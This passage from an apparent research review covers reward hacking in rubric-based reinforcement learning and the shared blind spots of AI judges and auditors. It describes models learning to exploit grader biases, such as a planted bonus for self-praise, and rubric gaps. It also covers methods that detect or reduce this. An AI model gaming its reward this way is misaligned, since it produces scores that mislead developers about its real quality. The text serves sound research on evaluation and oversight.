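Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating an implied point as stated. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether judges notice omissions by deleting the content that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%.

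Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the grader. In one test, the grader gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. Training with the bonus lowered a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4.

Checking every verdict with three expensive models is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap. They show the model a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers if it had seen only the question:

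gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the two averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3. If the first average later rises to −0.6 and the second stays the same, the gap narrows to −0.1. Without seeing the rubric, the model has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

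With the weak grader, the gap narrowed at first and then levelled off or widened, although the training reward kept rising. The gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, without consulting a panel.

The gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because the answers used as the standard follow the same incomplete rubric. The gap kept narrowing until the end of training in the medical run with the stronger grader, the run in which judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

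### Finding criteria during training

Language models can write criteria before training, but some problems appear only once the model being trained has learned to exploit its reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method, OnlineRubrics, that adds criteria during training. It compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. Another language model lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. By default, the method compares eight pairs of answers for each question and has about eight new criteria left after removing duplicates.

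In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric checks only that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but comparing them can suggest a new criterion that rewards the first addition or discourages the second.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. Each training step moves the model's parameters in a direction that depends on the reward, and the error in that direction has an upper limit:

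error ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

C depends on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a genuine missing criterion lowers the limit on the error, though the actual error may already be well below that limit. The formula doesn't guarantee that adding a wrong criterion will lower the limit.

Training with the extra criteria raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. The new criteria often concerned evidence, practicality or excessive detail, which suggests that the method finds real gaps. But the win rates don't measure how many of the criteria were valid.

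OnlineRubrics describes a suspected gap in words that a developer can check. But its instructions require every new criterion to come from something in one of the two answers, so it misses anything both answers leave out.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, without changing the rubric's wording. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards are still comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then raises the reward only some of the time.

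Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If two criteria both reward tidy organisation and each is dropped independently 50% of the time, the reward for tidiness disappears only 25% of the time. Dropping or keeping them as a pair raises this to 50%, and it worked better in the researchers' tests.

The researchers trained models with GPT-4o mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. Late in training, randomly dropping rubric criteria raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

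The method can't reveal a requirement missing from the full rubric, because every random selection lacks it too. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so these gains don't show whether the models improved on qualities that no rubric covered.

### Rewarding precision

Ryu and colleagues treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, since it measures how much of the desired content an answer includes. Their method, FORK, adds precision, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. In its simplest version, the two count equally:

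reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has a recall of 0.8, and 4 of its 10 sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.4 and its reward is 0.53. Deleting four useless sentences raises its precision to 4/6 and its reward to 0.73.

A grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the rubric. For each criterion, the grader divides one unit of credit among the sentences that address it, so five sentences repeating the same advice get a fifth each. The grader then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary, and separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

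The table compares FORK with other rewards for the same small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and the win rates are against the untrained model.

| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate, RubricHub medical (%) | Win rate, HealthBench (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9,195 |
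| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 22.1 | 8,736 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 3,533 |

FORK was the only one of these rewards that produced a model the judge usually preferred to the untrained one, though recall was a few points lower. Adding criteria for necessity and correctness helped far less, even though FORK rewards the same two qualities. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion for the whole answer gives no credit for removing one of ten bad sentences, while FORK's reward rises with each improvement.

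The comparison favours FORK somewhat, because GPT-5.4 had the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, and those instructions also emphasise accuracy and conciseness. FORK's win rates were still above 80% with a different set of instructions. The grader can use FORK's correctness check to penalise an error that no criterion anticipated, but only if it recognises the error.

FORK reduces the effect of rubric gaps without identifying them, and it could make some worse. It uses the rubric to decide what is necessary, so a correct and useful warning that the rubric's author forgot counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward. The trained model's average safety rating was higher than the untrained model's, so any loss of useful warnings did not outweigh the gains, but an average could hide the loss of a rarely needed warning.

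## Whether several AI evaluators miss the same things

Researchers often respond to an unreliable evaluator by adding more evaluators. Tu and colleagues, for example, pooled the findings of five benchmark auditors, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked a grader's rewards with a panel of three judges. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of the faults in a benchmark. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults.

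### Overlap beyond what accuracy predicts

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, since two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare models' agreement with what they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. They call the measure CAPA:

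CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 60% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, so their expected agreement is 36% + 5.3% = 41.3%. If they agree on 70% of the questions, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.413) ÷ (1 − 0.413) = 0.49. A value of 0 means the models overlap no more than their accuracy predicts. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

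Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions gave each model's true accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%), but Qwen2.5-72B marked more of its smaller relative's answers as correct (71% against 67% for Llama). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family.

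The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This evidence is correlational, and because it comes from multiple-choice questions, it may not apply to open-ended auditing.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected.

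On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. These effects are small compared with the total excess of 30 points, so choosing models from different companies would remove only part of the overlap. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, regardless of who developed the models.

### Shared misconceptions or hard questions

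In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how to read these results, although Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study. Even independent models will fail together more often than their overall accuracy implies if some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Each model is 60% accurate overall, as in the earlier example, but both will be wrong on 25% of the questions, not the 16% implied by their overall accuracy.

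Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question and included it in the expected agreement. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so a misconception that every model shares makes a question look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them shrank to the level of noise, but they reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't yet tell from the data which explanation is right.

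When every auditor misses a fault, it may just be hard to see, in which case a more capable auditor might find it. But the auditors may instead share a misconception, and then an auditor with different training or information might do better.

### What a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. For a panel of k judges, the formula is:

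effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks.

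All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single model and includes results from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Task | Models | Majority vote correct (%) | Best single model correct (%) |
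|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been checked. People also disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some of the answers counted as errors are minority opinions.

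Judges that apply rubrics show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated its answer in 96% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Here too, human raters had disagreed about most of the cases that more than one person had rated.

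For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority often outvoted it. An auditor looking for gaps can avoid this by keeping every finding, including those that only one model reports, though this produces more false alarms.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI auditors on 110 short programs with a defect and 150 without. A single reading by one auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings by the same auditor together flagged 30.0% of the defective programs, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three auditors together flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

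### Questions that people find easy

People can look for failures that models share. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students in a graduate course on AI each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong in October 2025. Some questions asked for a text string of an exact length or a picture of an animal with the wrong number of legs. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that were easy for models or too hard for people, which left 235 of about 287.

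Each question has a reference solution that lists the conditions for a correct answer and common mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash used these solutions to grade 38 models. It agreed with human graders on 96.6% of the text answers and 90.9% of the generated images that they checked.

GPT-5.5 scored highest on text questions (84%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on questions about pictures (67%). The best image generator got 55% of its tasks right. Every model struggled with fine visual detail. None exceeded 57% at counting objects in pictures or 42% at recognising attributes and patterns, although only six questions tested the latter. Other weaknesses varied by model. Gemini models, for instance, did better than GPT models on questions about objects and slightly worse on reasoning and language.

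These low scores don't prove that all the models failed on the same questions, since two models that each get 57% right could fail on different ones. The students also chose questions because chatbots had failed on them, which builds some shared failure into the test. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may reflect the weaknesses of the two models that the students mainly tried to fool. They have no scores for people, so they are making an informed guess about how easy the questions are. Models released since the study probably do better.

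### Estimating what nobody found

If two auditors work independently, the overlap between their findings can show roughly how many faults both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers use it to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. It resembles the Good-Turing estimate, which uses repetition within a text to infer what the text leaves out.

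Suppose auditor A finds 30 gaps in a benchmark, auditor B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30 gaps, or 60%. If B is equally likely to find any gap, B's 24 must be about 60% of the total, which is therefore 40:

estimated total = A's findings × B's findings ÷ findings in common = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the auditors have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 gaps, so about four remain.

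Now suppose the benchmark has 20 more gaps that neither auditor can detect, perhaps because both models learned the same mistaken idea of the subject. A still finds 30 gaps and B finds 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate stays at 40 although the true total is 60. Together they have found 36 gaps, which is 60% of the true total, not the 90% that the estimate suggests.

The estimate can be too low even when auditors are able to find every gap, because some gaps are harder to find than others. Suppose a benchmark has 20 obvious gaps and 20 subtle ones, and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding any obvious gap and a 10% chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each auditor finds 20 gaps and they have 16.4 in common, so the estimate is about 24 instead of 40. False alarms raise the estimate. If B's list also contained six false alarms that A didn't share, the first estimate would rise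 from 40 to 50. Someone therefore has to check the auditors' findings before using the formula.

More auditors make the estimate steadier, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four. But adding auditors with the same blind spot doesn't remove the error. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of the method on AI agents' actions, using several incomplete logs in place of auditors. In tests with real logging failures and a known total, a range meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so in 269 of 277 usable runs. In simulations, Theodoro made some logs 20% more likely to lose the actions that another log couldn't record. The range contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so the result gave no sign of the problem.

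Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, present another check that needs no answer key. They ask two models about opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and model pairs. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

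### What makes evaluators more independent

Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula for how often two evaluators accept the same false claim. It depends on their error rates on false claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two evaluators each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%, of items. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces this to 8.8%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.4 reduces it to 4.6%, so using a more accurate evaluator can prevent more shared errors than using one whose errors are less correlated with the other's.

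This helps to explain why mixing model families did little to reduce shared errors in their experiments. These used simple classifiers trained to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

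Choosing models whose errors differ may work better than choosing models from different companies. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Diversity, by their measure, rose by between 25% and 56%, and the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The researchers needed the right answers to choose the replacements, so the method requires some labelled examples.

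Giving evaluators different information has stronger support. Dong compared an AI auditor with a program that traced every number in a research report to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match their sources. In 25 other reports, the same wrong result also appeared in the results file and the log. The program flagged none of these, but the AI auditor flagged 23.

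In another of Dong's tests, a program that checked data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items. The AI auditor flagged 65 of the 140, along with only 2.9% of the sound items. Together the two methods flagged 112 faulty items, so both flagged 45. Capture-recapture would put the total number of faulty items at 92 × 65 ÷ 45, or about 133. This is close to the true 140, so the two methods' misses were nearly independent.

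Using different auditors doesn't help when none of them has the information needed to find a fault. Of the 110 defective programs in Dong's first test, 57 went undetected in all twenty readings. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the instructions didn't specify what the program should do in the case it got wrong. Only someone who knows what the author intended can find such a fault.

Human experts may bring that knowledge, and their errors seem to be less alike. Human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by Kohli's formula, although people also supplied the right answers in that test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Software engineers also noticed more of SWE-Bench Pro's overly lenient tests than AI reviewers did. But experts overlook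 things too, as the gaps in physicians' rubrics show.

An external source can correct an error that every evaluator shares. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed numbers in claims and had three small language models judge them. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9%, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. When the judges also had a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim. On a set of 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three accepted fell from ten to none, though their remaining errors were still correlated.

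The quality of the references matters. When a simple keyword search supplied them for the scientific claims, at most two false claims got past all three judges, but the share of true claims accepted fell from about 60% to 30%. References also made the judges worse at spotting claims that contradicted themselves. The judges accepted 14% of these with a reference and about 1% without one.
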